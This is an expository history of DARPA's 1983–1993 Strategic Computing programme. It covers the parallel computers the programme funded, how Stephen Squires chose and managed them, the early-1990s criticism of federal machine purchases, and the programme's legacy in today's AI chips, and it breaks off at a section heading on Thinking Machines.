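# DARPA's Strategic Computing parallel machines and the 1990s supercomputer shakeout

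## The programme, its machines and how they were chosen

Strategic Computing was a research programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 1983 to 1993. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, follow speech and plan well enough to drive a vehicle across country or advise a fighter pilot. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme, in addition to its ordinary budget for computing research. The money paid for better chips, faster computers, artificial intelligence (AI) software and three military applications, which were an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battle-management system for the Navy. For the computers, DARPA turned to parallel designs, in which many processors work on one problem at the same time. It backed a good number of these designs at once, including the Connection Machine, the Butterfly and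 Warp.

DARPA itself commissioned the main history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), from the historians Roland and Shiman. Their preface describes how badly the arrangement went. Stephen Squires, the official who had chosen the parallel machines, wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues, but they insisted on using documents as well. A later head of the computing office moved to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The money ran out before the book was finished. Roland and Shiman never got the full access to records that DARPA had promised, and found better papers in the garages and attics of former employees. They kept their independence, but their account of how Squires chose machines still relies on his memory. John Alic, reviewing the book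 in *Computer technology* (2003), thought it exemplary as history of technology but complained that it never compares the programme's budget with other spending on similar work. The book also contains factual slips, such as giving the peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer as 160 billion operations a second instead of about 160 million.

### Why parallel computers, and why 1983

The fastest computers of the day were vector supercomputers, sold chiefly by Cray Research. They had one or a few very fast processors that worked through long lists of numbers. Designers made them faster by raising the clock speed, packing in more electronics and shortening the wires, since signals now lost more time travelling than switching. These changes all raised the current, which produced more heat. Cray ran liquid coolant through channels in the Cray-1's circuit boards and filled the Cray-2 with it. Roland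 and Shiman report that many people in the field expected a "wall" beyond which better cooling and wiring would not help.

According to DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched the programme, better circuits would speed up single-processor machines by at most 20 to 30 percent a year. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, thought that intelligent software would need about a thousand times the available computing power to run in real time. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take 26 to 38 years.

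An example in the plan illustrates Kahn's factor. A university robot that steered itself down corridors had to analyse the scene after every metre, and each analysis took 15 minutes. To move at a walking pace of a metre a second, it would have had to finish each one in about one second. The vehicle DARPA had in mind would face harder scenes at higher speed. DARPA expected its vision alone to need a trillion operations a second, when reasonably priced machines managed fewer than 100 million.

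Kahn considered three ways to seek a thousandfold improvement. Exotic chip materials held some promise, but not for a gain that large. Better software would help, but nobody could write it for machines that did not yet exist. That left computer architecture, above all parallelism, which most researchers already accepted as the way forward, though they did not agree on its form.

Congress also had political reasons to fund the programme. In 1981 and 1982 Japan was preparing its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, and American politicians worried about losing the industry. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, tied Kahn's idea to that worry and to the Reagan administration's military build-up. Kahn has always maintained that the logic of the technology drove the programme, while Roland and Shiman give the politics equal weight. The two accounts are compatible,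 since the wall explains the choice of parallel machines, and Japan and the Cold War explain much of the budget's timing and size.

### Serial and parallel computing

A conventional, or serial, computer has one processor and a separate memory. The processor fetches an instruction and data from memory, carries out the operation, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. This layout, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, made sense in the 1940s, when processors were fast and expensive and memories slow and cheap. By the 1980s manufacturers made both from silicon. Hillis (1985), in *The Connection Machine*, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that about 97 percent of the silicon in a large computer sat idle at any moment, nearly all of it in the memory. Adding memory increased the idle share. Engineers call the limit on how fast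 data can move between processor and memory the von Neumann bottleneck.

Parallel computers differ in how their processors get instructions. In a SIMD machine (single instruction, multiple data), every processor carries out the same instruction at the same time on its own data. The programmer writes one program, much like an ordinary one, and the speedup comes from processing a large amount of data in the same way. In a MIMD machine (multiple instruction, multiple data), each processor runs its own program. This suits a wider range of problems, but someone has to divide each problem into pieces and synchronize them.

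Parallel machines also differ in how their processors reach data. In a distributed-memory machine, each processor has its own memory and gets all other data through messages. In a shared-memory machine, any processor can read or write any location, which makes programming easier but puts more demand on the network that carries the requests.

Amdahl's law limits how much any parallel machine can speed up a job. If a fraction *s* of the job has to run serially, *N* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). With one percent of the work serial, 128 processors give a speed-up of about 56, and 65,536 processors give only about 100. A massively parallel machine, meaning one with hundreds to tens of thousands of processors, is therefore worthwhile only for problems that are almost entirely parallel.

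### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis proposed the Connection Machine for AI in 1981, while he was a graduate student at MIT. Researchers often stored knowledge as a network of concepts, in which a link meaning "colour of" might join "apple" to "red". Answering a simple everyday question could mean searching a huge number of links one after another. Hillis wanted to give each concept its own small processor, so that the search could spread along all the links at once.

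The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had its own 4,096 bits of memory. *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* (1988), by Tucker and Robertson of the company that built the machine, describes two networks. The first was a flat grid that linked each processor to its four neighbours. The second linked the 4,096 chips, each with sixteen processors, in a twelve-dimensional hypercube. Each chip was directly connected to twelve others, and a message could reach any chip in at most twelve hops. An ordinary computer, the front end, held the program, and a control unit broadcast the instructions to all the processors. The machine was therefore SIMD, with distributed memory.

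Its processors were slow. Each took about 24 microseconds to add two 32-bit numbers, working through them one pair of bits at a time and keeping the carry. But all 65,536 could add at once, for a total of about two billion additions a second.

Smoothing an image suits this method well. An image 256 pixels square has one pixel for each processor of a full CM-1. Each processor stores the brightness of its pixel and a running total that starts at zero. On the first instruction, every processor sends its brightness to the neighbour on its right and adds the value arriving from its left to its total. Three more instructions do the same for the other directions, so each total is then the sum of the four neighbours' brightnesses. A last instruction divides the total by four, which in binary means dropping the last two digits. A stray pixel of brightness 200, with neighbours at 40, 44, 38 and 42,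 becomes 41. The number of steps is the same for an image of any size, provided there is a processor for every pixel.

Hillis imagined a machine with a million processors, performing four million operations in the time normally needed for four. The real machine had fewer, so to handle an image of a million pixels, each processor had to simulate sixteen. Each simulated processor had a sixteenth of a real processor's memory and ran at about a sixteenth of its speed.

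### The Butterfly

Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts research company, had been developing the Butterfly with DARPA money since the 1970s. The machine used far fewer and far more powerful processors, which BBN bought ready-made. They were Motorola 68000s, commodity microprocessors that were cheap because they were made in large numbers, and Apple soon afterwards used the same chip in the Macintosh. Up to 256 of them could work together, each running its own program, so the Butterfly was a MIMD machine.

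All the memory was on the processor boards, but any processor could use any of it. When a program requested a memory location, a controller on the processor's board checked the address. If the location was on the same board, the controller fetched the contents directly. Otherwise it sent a request through the switch that gave the machine its name, and the controller on the other board sent back the contents. The switch was a network of small junctions, each with four inputs and four outputs. Each layer of junctions multiplied the number of possible destinations by four, so four layers could connect a board to any of 256.

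Programmers could treat the Butterfly's memory as a single shared memory, but access times varied. *Large-Scale Parallel Programming* (LeBlanc, Scott and Brown, 1988) reports on three years with a 128-processor Butterfly at the University of Rochester. Reading from another board took about five times as long as reading locally, and it also slowed the processor whose memory was in use. So programmers copied data to their own board, worked on it there and sent back the result, but this lost some of the convenience that shared memory was meant to provide. To smooth an image, they gave each processor a strip of it. Early users also had to deal with unreliable software and missing documentation. Even so, neural network simulations that had taken the Rochester group hours now took minutes.

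### Warp

At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, H. T. Kung's group worked on systolic arrays: chains or grids of processors through which data flow in step, each processor doing one part of the work. The name refers to the pumping of the heart, though an assembly line is the closer comparison. Annaratone, Arnould and colleagues (1987), in *The Warp Computer*, describe a typical Warp as ten cells in a row, each capable of 10 million floating-point operations a second. (Floating-point arithmetic, on numbers written in a form of scientific notation, is the staple of scientific computing.)

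A workstation controlled the machine, and data entered at one end of the row of ten cells. Each cell took a number from its input queue, worked on it and placed the result in the next cell's queue, while that cell worked on earlier data. If a cell's own queue was empty or the next cell's queue was full, it stopped until data arrived or space opened. Once data had filled the row, all the cells worked at the same time.

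Each queue held 512 numbers so that the array could keep earlier pixels until it needed them. An image enters the array row by row, so a pixel's upper neighbour, which smoothing requires, arrives one whole row before the pixel itself. Each cell also had its own program memory, so the ten cells could all run the same program or divide up a sequence of tasks, with one group smoothing, for example, and the next looking for edges. The designers found Warp several hundred times faster than a VAX 11/780 on the vision and signal work they had built it for. The VAX was a ten-year-old minicomputer by then, which made Warp look better, but many laboratories still used machines like it. General Electric made the production version, which cost about $350,000.

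### What Squires took from ILLIAC IV

Kahn gave the architecture work to Stephen Squires, who came to DARPA in August 1983 from the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking service, where he had written systems software. Squires remembered that the agency's first Crays had arrived without even an operating system.

Kahn's office had previously funded only one large computer project, the ILLIAC IV, which the University of Illinois designed and the Burroughs Corporation built. The 1960s plan was for four quadrants of 64 processors each and a billion operations a second, at a cost of $8 million. DARPA paid $31 million for one quadrant, which ran at about a twentieth of the intended speed. Burroughs finished it in 1972, but it needed three more years of repairs before users could rely on it.

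Eric Gilliam, who writes histories of DARPA projects, traces the early overruns to two components. Texas Instruments could not make the advanced chip packages the design required, which added a year and $4 million. The team switched to smaller standard packages, which made everything bigger and more expensive, and had to redo the boards and wiring from scratch. Burroughs then failed to produce a workable thin-film memory, which added another year and $2 million. Roland and Shiman say the first problem caused the second, because the replacement chips took up so much room that Burroughs had to give up the thin-film memory. In both accounts, the designers had put several untried parts into one machine, and trouble with one part delayed the whole machine and raised its cost.

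Kahn thought well of the ILLIAC IV. From 1975 it was the fastest computer in the world for some problems, such as fluid flow, and it pioneered semiconductor memory and the computer-aided design of circuit boards. But Squires called the machine "pure frontal assault" and a model of what to avoid.

### The rules

His remedy, which he called the gray code approach, was for each project to change as few technologies as possible, preferably one, so that engineers could trace any fault to its source. The name presumably comes from the Gray code used in digital engineering, in which each number differs from the next by a single binary digit. Under this approach, the first wave of machines would use no exotic chips or packaging and would rely on a conventional computer as a front end. They only had to work well enough to show that parallel computing was practical, even if they could not beat a Cray.

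Although each project was cautious, DARPA chose to fund many kinds of parallel machine, along with the chips, languages and programming tools they all needed. The ILLIAC IV had been a bet on a single design, and Squires held that nobody could yet say which kind was best. DARPA wanted to build a technology base, a shared stock of components, software, methods and trained people from which others could make many machines. Contractors had to let anyone use the technology they developed with the programme's money.

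Each project's funding depended on its place in a maturity model, in which Squires distinguished four stages: ideas still on paper, simulations and small prototypes, full working prototypes that a factory could build, and finished commercial products. A project that made good progress moved up a stage and got more money, while one that had stalled, usually after two years, lost its funding.

Squires cared most about the step from small prototype to manufacturable machine, where earlier university projects had tended to stop. He usually required universities to take an industrial partner for that step. Builders of full prototypes also had to supply system software (operating systems, compilers and programming tools) and some application programs. Graduate students had to be able to work with the machines, because training people was part of the purpose.

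### From ninety-two replies to six prototypes

In February 1984 Squires published a call for information in the *Commerce Business Daily*, the government's bulletin for contractors, inviting firms and universities to describe what they could do. Ninety-two replied, two-thirds of them from industry. About a hundred of Squires's colleagues across the government read the replies, and a week-long review followed. Nobody expected the call to lead directly to a contract.

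Hillis had founded a company, Thinking Machines, in June 1983 with Sheryl Handler, who ran an economic consulting firm. Squires recalled taking their proposal home and reading it all night. The company, which would go bankrupt ten years later, already had a workable chip design, which removed much of the risk. Squires had the company add links for long-distance messages, so that the machine could handle more than the AI problems Hillis had in mind, and he ruled out floating-point hardware. Leaving out that hardware kept the cost down. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA also had a reason it did not advertise, which was that it did not want Cray and other supercomputer makers to think it was sponsoring a competitor.

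DARPA agreed to pay $3 million over two years for a prototype with 16,384 processors, with an option to expand it to the full 65,536 for another $1.65 million. The design was scalable, so the builders could make the machine much larger by adding racks of identical circuit boards, with little new engineering. Thinking Machines used the award as a seal of approval to raise $16 million from private investors.

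About forty of the other replies looked promising, and Squires asked for detailed proposals. Officials from DARPA and the Navy judged them on technical merit, cost, scalability and the chance of reaching the market. By March 1985 they had picked six contractors to build full prototypes, all of them companies:

- BBN, for Monarch, a massively parallel relative of the Butterfly
- Encore, for UltraMax, which was to combine 16,000 processors
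- IBM, with New York University, for the RP3, a shared-memory machine of 512 processors
- General Electric, for a machine to run AI programs in real time
- AT&T, with Columbia University, for a signal processor to attach to Columbia's parallel computer DADO
- ESL, for MOSAIC, a switch to connect processors of different kinds

At least four more firms received money for simulations and small prototypes. For fiscal years 1985 to 1987, DARPA allotted about $85 million to architectures as a whole.

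Squires's rules may have had only limited influence on these choices. The Butterfly expansion won approval in August 1983, the month he arrived, and work on Warp began that October. Both grew out of research that DARPA was already funding, and he initiated neither. Even Hillis had been receiving DARPA money at MIT since 1981. Monarch fits the rules least well, because its plan called for new processors, switching chips, memory controllers and packaging, and some of its chips needed finer features than DARPA's own chip-making service could yet deliver. The plan closely resembled that of the ILLIAC IV, and BBN gave the project up in 1989 after delays and overruns. Roland and Shiman suspect that Squires's method was incomplete when he sent out the call in 1984, and that he worked it out while running the programme.

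## The view that the bets paid off in technology

Squires and Kahn regarded the technology base as Strategic Computing's real product, so a cancelled machine could still count as a gain if it trained students, supplied a part for another machine or showed that an idea would not work. John Hennessy, a Stanford computer architect and later the university's president, was more enthusiastic. Roland and Shiman report his view that one designer after another had failed to get past the same barrier until Squires used parallelism to lead them past it.

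Hennessy was not a neutral judge, because DARPA had funded his research. Officials of the federal High Performance Computing and Communications programme, which succeeded Strategic Computing, told Congress in 1994 that his MIPS processor design had gone more or less directly from DARPA research to the market (HPCC Program 1994). The limit on speed was also further off than Kahn and Squires had thought, since Cray kept releasing faster machines throughout the 1980s. And if failures count as contributions, it is hard to judge any programme unsuccessful. The defenders' case depends on whether particular ideas, parts and people from the programme can be traced to later machines.

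### What became of the projects

Warp went from university prototype to chip. Kung's group had two cells running in June 1985. General Electric and Honeywell each delivered a ten-cell prototype in 1986, and General Electric won a $2.6 million contract for the production version, which it began delivering in April 1987. By then Carnegie Mellon was working with Intel to fit a cell's computing and communication circuits onto a single chip, the iWarp. Intel had working chips at the end of 1989 and delivered two 64-cell machines to a Navy laboratory in San Diego in 1990. Each cell fitted on a three-by-five-inch card and performed 20 million floating-point operations a second, twice as many as the original. The cells could pass data down a line in the systolic manner or exchange messages across a grid.

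The Connection Machine also met its targets. Thinking Machines finished the 16,384-processor prototype in May 1985, six weeks early, and the full machine by the end of that year. Its successor, the CM-2, included the floating-point hardware that Squires had ruled out for the first model. According to Gilliam, David Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, recalled that most early customers used the floating-point chips in a conventional way and largely ignored the 65,536 small processors.

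Other projects ended early. DARPA cancelled Columbia's DADO and its sister machine Non-Von, designed for searching large databases, because Squires saw few new ideas in them. It dropped General Electric's Cross-Omega machine in early 1988 because it overlapped with other work. IBM's RP3 had no serious technical fault, but IBM treated it as a private test bed and refused to build copies for other researchers. DARPA withdrew, and IBM continued the project alone.

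Some of the discarded work found modest use elsewhere. Non-Von had a storage system that used many disk heads at once. The programme's rules allowed Thinking Machines to borrow the idea, and it built a "data vault" of 42 ordinary disks that the Connection Machine could read in parallel. AT&T's signal processor for DADO led to a commercial computer called ASPEN. The Navy took a 31-node version to sea in a submarine, where it calculated targets' movements more than six times as fast as other methods.

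### Touchstone and Monarch

Touchstone, a series of machines that Intel built under a DARPA contract, was the clearest test of Squires's gray code approach, in which each project changed as few technologies as possible. Intel started from the iPSC, a parallel computer it already sold, and planned four steps.

| Machine | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Iota | March 1989 | Better input and output for the iPSC |
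| Gamma | December 1989 | Intel's new i860 processor in place of the old one |
| Delta | 1991 | More processors and a new communications network |
| Sigma | Planned for 1992 | Up to 2,000 processors, a better network and new chip packaging |

If Gamma performed poorly, engineers could look first at the i860, because they had already tested most of the rest of the design in Iota. The later machines were held less strictly to one change each, and the plan for Sigma called for three at once.

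Delta's network used routing chips from Charles Seitz's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In the first machines of this type, each processor along a route received a whole message before passing it on, so a message that took 100 microseconds to cross one link needed about 1,000 to cross ten. Seitz's routers sent the front of a message onward while the rest was still arriving, which cut the time for ten links to little more than 100 microseconds. Programmers no longer had to worry much about which processors were neighbours. According to the HPCC Program, several manufacturers adopted Caltech's routing in commercial systems.

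DARPA wanted Delta only as a test of the routers, but researchers liked the machine so much that a group of them raised money for a larger one. DARPA then added $9.3 million. In May 1991 a 128-processor Delta reached 8.6 billion floating-point operations a second, beating a record that the CM-2 had set two months earlier. Intel sold the commercial version as the Paragon.

Monarch broke the rule from the start because it had many untried parts. DARPA tried to limit the risk with a cautious schedule, under which BBN would build 1,024 processors first and perhaps 8,000 later, and would test the other parts while it waited for the processor chips. But BBN expected scientific customers to want floating-point arithmetic and larger processors, so it added both to the design, apparently without DARPA's permission. Chip prices rose, BBN had trouble with the design tools, and DARPA's chip-making service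 was years late with the finer features the plan required. DARPA added $385,000 to the original $4.8 million to get one prototype finished, but it declined to order more. DARPA and BBN also quarrelled over BBN's wish to keep some of the technology to itself. After giving up Monarch, BBN used parts of the work in a commercial computer, the TC2000.

The contrast between Intel and BBN favours Squires's rule, but their different access to processors may also explain it. Both companies started with a working parallel computer. Intel, a large chip manufacturer, had a new processor of its own to put in its next machine, while BBN had to design processors specially for Monarch and depended on DARPA's service to make them.

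### Project THOTH

Roland and Shiman's second comparison is with Project THOTH, which the National Security Agency, Squires's former employer, started at about the same time to build a general-purpose supercomputer a thousand times as fast as a Cray. Six contractors would study possible designs, two or three would propose detailed ones, and one would build the machine. The agency took more than a year to write its requirements and another year to sign some of the contracts. Meanwhile, chips improved and the plans went out of date. Because the contractors were competing, officials could not openly help them correct their designs and could only hint at problems by asking questions. The agency canceled the project in 1988, before any construction.

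Larry Tarbell, who managed THOTH for over two years, thought that even if it had succeeded, it would have been a one-of-a-kind machine that was very hard to program. His view supports Squires's preference for many small bets over one large one. But a fair comparison would need several projects like THOTH, because DARPA could cite the survivors among its some two dozen architecture projects, while THOTH could only succeed or fail as a whole.

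### Evidence that parallel machines worked

In *1989 — The First Year of the Parallel Supercomputer*, Fox (1989) surveyed 84 applications that researchers had tried on parallel computers, in fields from biology to astronomy. About 90 percent ran well and would keep getting faster on machines with more processors, if the problem was large. Roughly half suited a SIMD machine directly.

Fox also compared machines on a simulation of the force that binds quarks together. A full CM-2 ran it at 900 million floating-point operations a second, against 60 million for one processor of a Cray X-MP. The largest X-MP had four processors, so the CM-2's lead over the whole machine would have been closer to four to one. The problem suited parallel machines unusually well because it repeats the same calculation at every point of a regular grid. Fox's funds came from the Department of Energy, the National Science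 Foundation and IBM, among others, so parallel computing was also advancing without DARPA.

The fullest official defence is the National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995). It reviewed the successor programme and the work that led to it, judged the programme "generally successful so far" and credited it with making parallel computing widely accepted. The reasoning appears in an appendix, the National Academies' *The High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative*. Few people had written parallel algorithms because there were hardly any machines to run them on, and the shortage of algorithms gave people little reason to buy the machines. The government broke this cycle by funding machines that had little market and giving researchers access to them.

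The committee admitted that its verdict was qualitative. One of its two chairmen, Ivan Sutherland, had headed DARPA's computing office when it started the ILLIAC IV. The committee also reported a dissent by the computer scientist Borko Furht, who had written in November 1994 that the market for massively parallel machines had collapsed and that universities should stop teaching advanced parallel programming. It replied that Silicon Graphics had sold more than 3,500 of its new parallel machines since September 1993 and that IBM had 230 orders for its SP2. But many buyers at first ran their machines as ordinary single-processor computers, and the committee expected moderate parallelism to prevail for several years. Its figures show that parallel computing had found customers, but they are much weaker evidence of demand for machines with thousands of processors.

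A supercomputer that disappoints as a product can still yield techniques that later machines use. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) traces this pattern back to IBM's Stretch, a government-backed supercomputer of the early 1960s. Few customers bought Stretch, but IBM and others reused its methods, including techniques, now standard in microprocessors, for overlapping the steps of successive instructions.

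### What survives in AI chips

The systolic array is the clearest example of a technology that survived. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, has one at its centre. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Norman Jouppi and colleagues who designed the first TPU, describes that chip's array as a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers, each holding one of the network's weights. Inputs move across the grid while running sums move down it. At each step, a multiplier multiplies the incoming input by its weight, adds the product to the incoming sum, and passes on the input and the new sum. The chip can use each input 256 times after fetching it once, which saves a great deal of energy. Google kept the systolic design in its later TPUs, and Amazon uses one in its Trainium chips.

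The TPU's link to Kung's research is documented, since its designers cite work that he published with Charles Leiserson in 1980, three years before Strategic Computing began. The TPU's simple multipliers also resemble the arrays in that early work more than they resemble Warp, in which each cell ran its own program. DARPA's programme showed that systolic machines could be practical and flexible, but it did not produce the idea that Google used.

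The best-documented link to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI developers train their models, is in software. In 1986 Danny Hillis and his colleague Guy Steele published *Data Parallel Algorithms*, a set of methods for the Connection Machine. One of them computes running totals, a task that seems to require working in sequence because each total depends on the one before. Take the numbers 3, 1, 7, 0. In the first step, every processor adds the number one place to its left, if there is one, which gives 3, 4, 8, 7. In the second step, every processor adds the number two places to its left, which gives the correct totals, 3, 4, 11, 11. The distance doubles at each step, so 65,536 numbers need 16 steps. *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA* (2007), by Mark Harris and colleagues, explains how to compute running totals on Nvidia's GPUs and begins with Hillis and Steele's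 method.

GPU hardware resembles the Strategic Computing machines more than it descends from them. An Nvidia GPU issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, each working on its own data, much as the Connection Machine's control unit broadcast instructions to its processors. Nvidia calls such a group a "warp", a word its engineers took from weaving, not from Carnegie Mellon's Warp machine. GPUs developed in the video game market.

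Some of the knowledge reached industry through researchers who moved there. William Dally studied under Seitz at Caltech and then led the J-Machine project, a parallel computer effort that DARPA funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became Nvidia's chief scientist in 2009.

### From machine intelligence to a teraflops

Roland and Shiman's main objection is that the programme never integrated its parts. The 1983 plan promised that better chips would make faster computers possible, that those computers would run intelligent software, and that the software would drive vehicles and advise pilots. The computers arrived, but researchers could not build a general-purpose expert system (a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists) or a vision program that could reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture of a scene. When Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab self-driving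 vehicle went on the road, it relied on a laptop from outside the programme.

From 1987 Squires pursued a new goal, a teraflops machine, capable of a trillion operations a second, for scientific and engineering work such as aircraft design. In theory a million processors could reach that speed by each doing a million operations a second, or one processor could do all trillion, though he thought a single processor that fast was impossible. He judged a thousand processors at a billion operations a second each the least risky choice, and expected to reach the goal through several generations of machines, each ten times as capable as the last. By late 1988 he was proposing to spend more than $1.1 billion over seven years. Roland and Shiman think that speed had become an end in itself, and that Squires assumed users would come once the machine existed.

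His plan merged with a wider federal effort. Several agencies had worried since 1983 about scientists' poor access to supercomputers and about Japanese competition. Squires served as executive secretary for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *A Research and Development Strategy for High Performance Computing* (1987), which called a teraflops feasible within five years. Its list of "grand challenges" still included speech recognition, vision and automated reasoning, next to fluid flow, new materials and fusion, so Roland and Shiman go too far when they write that the strategy left out AI. But AI was now one use among several. Senator Al Gore backed the effort, mainly for the sake of computer networks, and the High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991. Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993.

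The defenders can reply that Kahn never believed anyone could schedule discoveries. He wanted to build the technology base and see what it made possible, while Cooper added the vehicle and the pilot's associate to win over Congress and the armed services. Roland and Shiman grant that Kahn's view looks more realistic in hindsight, and that the programme probably spent its money as well as most government research does. Speech recognition also met its goals. But Kahn himself had justified the computers by what intelligent software would need, so he cannot attribute the whole promise to salesmanship.

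Supporters of this view can also argue that the technology needed time. The National Research Council found that major computing innovations had usually taken 10 to 15 years to get from research to commercial success. AI on parallel hardware took longer. The breakthrough usually cited came 27 years after the first Connection Machine, in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two Nvidia GPUs.

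That breakthrough weakens part of the objection. Roland and Shiman, writing in 2002, treated number-crunching and machine intelligence as different goals, and thought that turning to number-crunching meant abandoning machine intelligence. But modern neural networks largely multiply and add huge tables of numbers, which is the kind of work a teraflops machine does best. Squires had moved towards the hardware AI would need, though not for that reason. In 1984 he had left floating-point arithmetic out of the Connection Machine partly because AI did not seem to require it.

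Even the programme's defenders on the 1995 committee wanted changes. They advised the government to treat teraflops performance as a direction for research rather than an end goal, to stop paying computer companies to develop commercial hardware, and to stop buying machines to stimulate the industry.

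## The view that federal buying distorted the market, and the test of the shakeout

Critics had complained for years about machine placement, DARPA's practice of buying computers for researchers or arranging their purchase, before the committee advised it to stop buying machines to stimulate the industry. They said that DARPA paid a few companies to design parallel computers and then found customers for the machines, so those companies never had to prove their products in an open market. The complaints reached Congress in the spring of 1993, and Squires lost his job by the end of that autumn.

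### What the auditors found

The main evidence for the charge is in *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. DARPA had helped place 44 Intel systems and 24 Connection Machines, but it had taken no part in any major purchase of new machines from their rivals at the time, such as Kendall Square Research, MasPar and nCUBE.

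DARPA had a good reason to place machines, because a federal laboratory could need two or three years to buy a large computer through normal channels, and by then a new generation was on sale. DARPA's development contracts let the government buy early copies quickly and at a discount. GAO accepted this reasoning for prototypes, but researchers and manufacturers told its auditors that two or three machines at key sites would have been enough for testing. Intel's first two Touchstone deliveries were rough prototypes, but the later ones were finished commercial models. Some of these went to people studying uses such as anti-submarine warfare, who could have worked with a rival's machine.

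DARPA did not pay for every machine it placed. Other agencies paid for 15 of the 32 Touchstones on GAO's list and covered about two-thirds of the total cost. They were willing to spend their own money on Intel's machines, which weakens the charge that DARPA imposed them. But DARPA gave them a quick way to buy the machines, often at a lower price, and Intel's rivals had no such help.

Laboratories also had little information for comparing machines. One NASA official had heard the CM-5, the last Connection Machine, called everything from "terrific" to "atrocious" but had seen no figures. DARPA opposed a standard set of speed tests, arguing that the designs differed too much.

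GAO's other main finding was that system software was too primitive. Programmers had to know how a machine arranged its memory and often had to specify every exchange of data between processors. Some errors depended on timing. If one processor read a number just before another updated it, the program gave a wrong answer, but the error might disappear on the next run if the order changed. No tool could reliably trace these errors. Software companies also hesitated to write programs for machines that might soon be obsolete.

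DARPA's $275 million budget for high-performance computing in fiscal year 1993 included $119.5 million for computer systems and $49.7 million for software and algorithms, with the rest for networks, basic research and training. Together, all the agencies in the federal programme budgeted more for software and algorithms ($332 million) than for systems ($206.9 million), so DARPA's budget alone overstates the neglect of software. However, the other agencies concentrated on applications. DARPA paid for hardware up to full prototypes but usually left the later stages of software development to others, although Squires's rules required builders to supply system software.

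DARPA replied that it had funded most of the prominent researchers in parallel software. It had also invited companies without development contracts to join the placement programme in January 1992, and had helped pay for upgrades to two Kendall Square machines. GAO answered that upgrades were not new systems and that DARPA had not yet placed any machine under the new rule. By July DARPA had a $20 million purchasing arrangement with MasPar. Osuna and Weingarten (1993), in *Computing Research News Bytes*, reported that GAO had cleared DARPA of accusations of serious misconduct. In a later follow-up, GAO reported that DARPA was doing more work on system software and that the placement programme was open to all vendors, but was much smaller and aimed at military uses.

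Roland and Shiman connect Squires's removal with the charge of favouritism. Their text dates it to August 1993 and their chronology to September.

### Gordon Bell's argument

The best-known critic was Gordon Bell, who had led the design of Digital Equipment's minicomputers and later ran the National Science Foundation's computing directorate. In *Ultracomputers* (1992), Bell attacked what he called "State" computers, which the government paid companies to design and then bought. He argued that laboratories that received such machines had little reason to test them first on their own programs. The purchases also took away the adventurous customers that privately financed newcomers depended on, and DARPA had to keep supporting any company it had started.

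Bell did not object to DARPA's support for university research, which had led to successful companies such as Sun and MIPS. He wanted the government to give money to scientists with demanding problems and let them choose their computers through open bidding, after trials on their own work.

Bell was blunter in an interview with the trade newsletter *High Performance Computing and Communications Week*. In McCormack (1993), *Gordon Bell Makes His Case*, he estimated that $350 million to $500 million had gone into Thinking Machines and called the result "an absolute disaster". That sum combined DARPA's money, private investment and government purchases, and much of it paid for computers that customers received, so it is not a measure of subsidy.

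The newsletter printed replies from both companies. Danny Hillis wrote that Thinking Machines had received only about $2.3 million a year in government research contracts. He said that almost all its other income came from sales, many of them repeat orders, and that it had competed for its government sales. But the government buyers he listed were the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and classified users, and Roland and Shiman report that the commercial sector bought only about a tenth of the company's machines. His reply showed that the company didn't live on grants, but it didn't rebut the claim that the company depended on the government.

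Intel replied that it had installed nearly 400 systems, which would make DARPA's 44 placements about a ninth of the total. Customers had accepted 21 of the 30 Paragons it had shipped, and its buyers included the brokerage Prudential Securities. Intel also objected that Bell was not impartial. He was a consultant to Kendall Square Research and, according to Intel, had an office at its headquarters. In *Ultracomputers* he had called that company's machine the likely blueprint for the future. He had also been chief technical officer of Encore when DARPA chose it for a development contract in 1985.

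### Peak speed and delivered speed

Bell's technical complaint does not depend on his motives. He thought DARPA had become fixated on peak speed, the rate a machine would reach if no processor had to wait. By Amdahl's law, if 5 percent of a job has to run serially, 1,000 processors speed it up only about 19.6 times, so the machine delivers about 2 percent of its peak. For 1,000 processors to reach even half of their peak, no more than about a thousandth of the job can be serial.

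Suppose each of the 1,000 processors performs 100 million operations a second, for a peak of 100 billion. A vector supercomputer has 16 processors that each perform a billion, for a peak of 16 billion. If 5 percent of the job is serial and nothing else slows either machine, the parallel machine delivers about 2 billion operations a second and the vector machine about 9 billion.

Memory speed lowers the figure further. Each processing node of the CM-5 had a peak of 128 million operations a second, but its memory could supply or store only 64 million numbers a second. Adding two lists of numbers takes three transfers per addition, two to fetch the numbers and one to store the sum. Bell pointed out that this limited the node to about 21 million operations a second on that task.

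These calculations assume a job of fixed size. Scientists who get a bigger machine often take on a bigger problem, in which the serial part may be a much smaller share of the work. Most of the applications Fox surveyed ran well for this reason. Bell accepted the point but thought few users had problems that large. Intel's Touchstone Delta, which had a peak speed of 20 billion operations a second, could reach 14 billion on matrices with about 25,000 rows, but typical supercomputer jobs used matrices with about 1,000.

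The gap between sustained and peak speed was already closing for some work. The issue that carried Bell's interview also announced the finalists for the parallel-computing prize he sponsored. Twelve entries had sustained more than a quarter of their machines' peak speed. Bell said that the CM-5 had reached 60 billion operations a second, about half its peak, and that users were "finally getting something out of the computer".

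### The rise and fall of Thinking Machines

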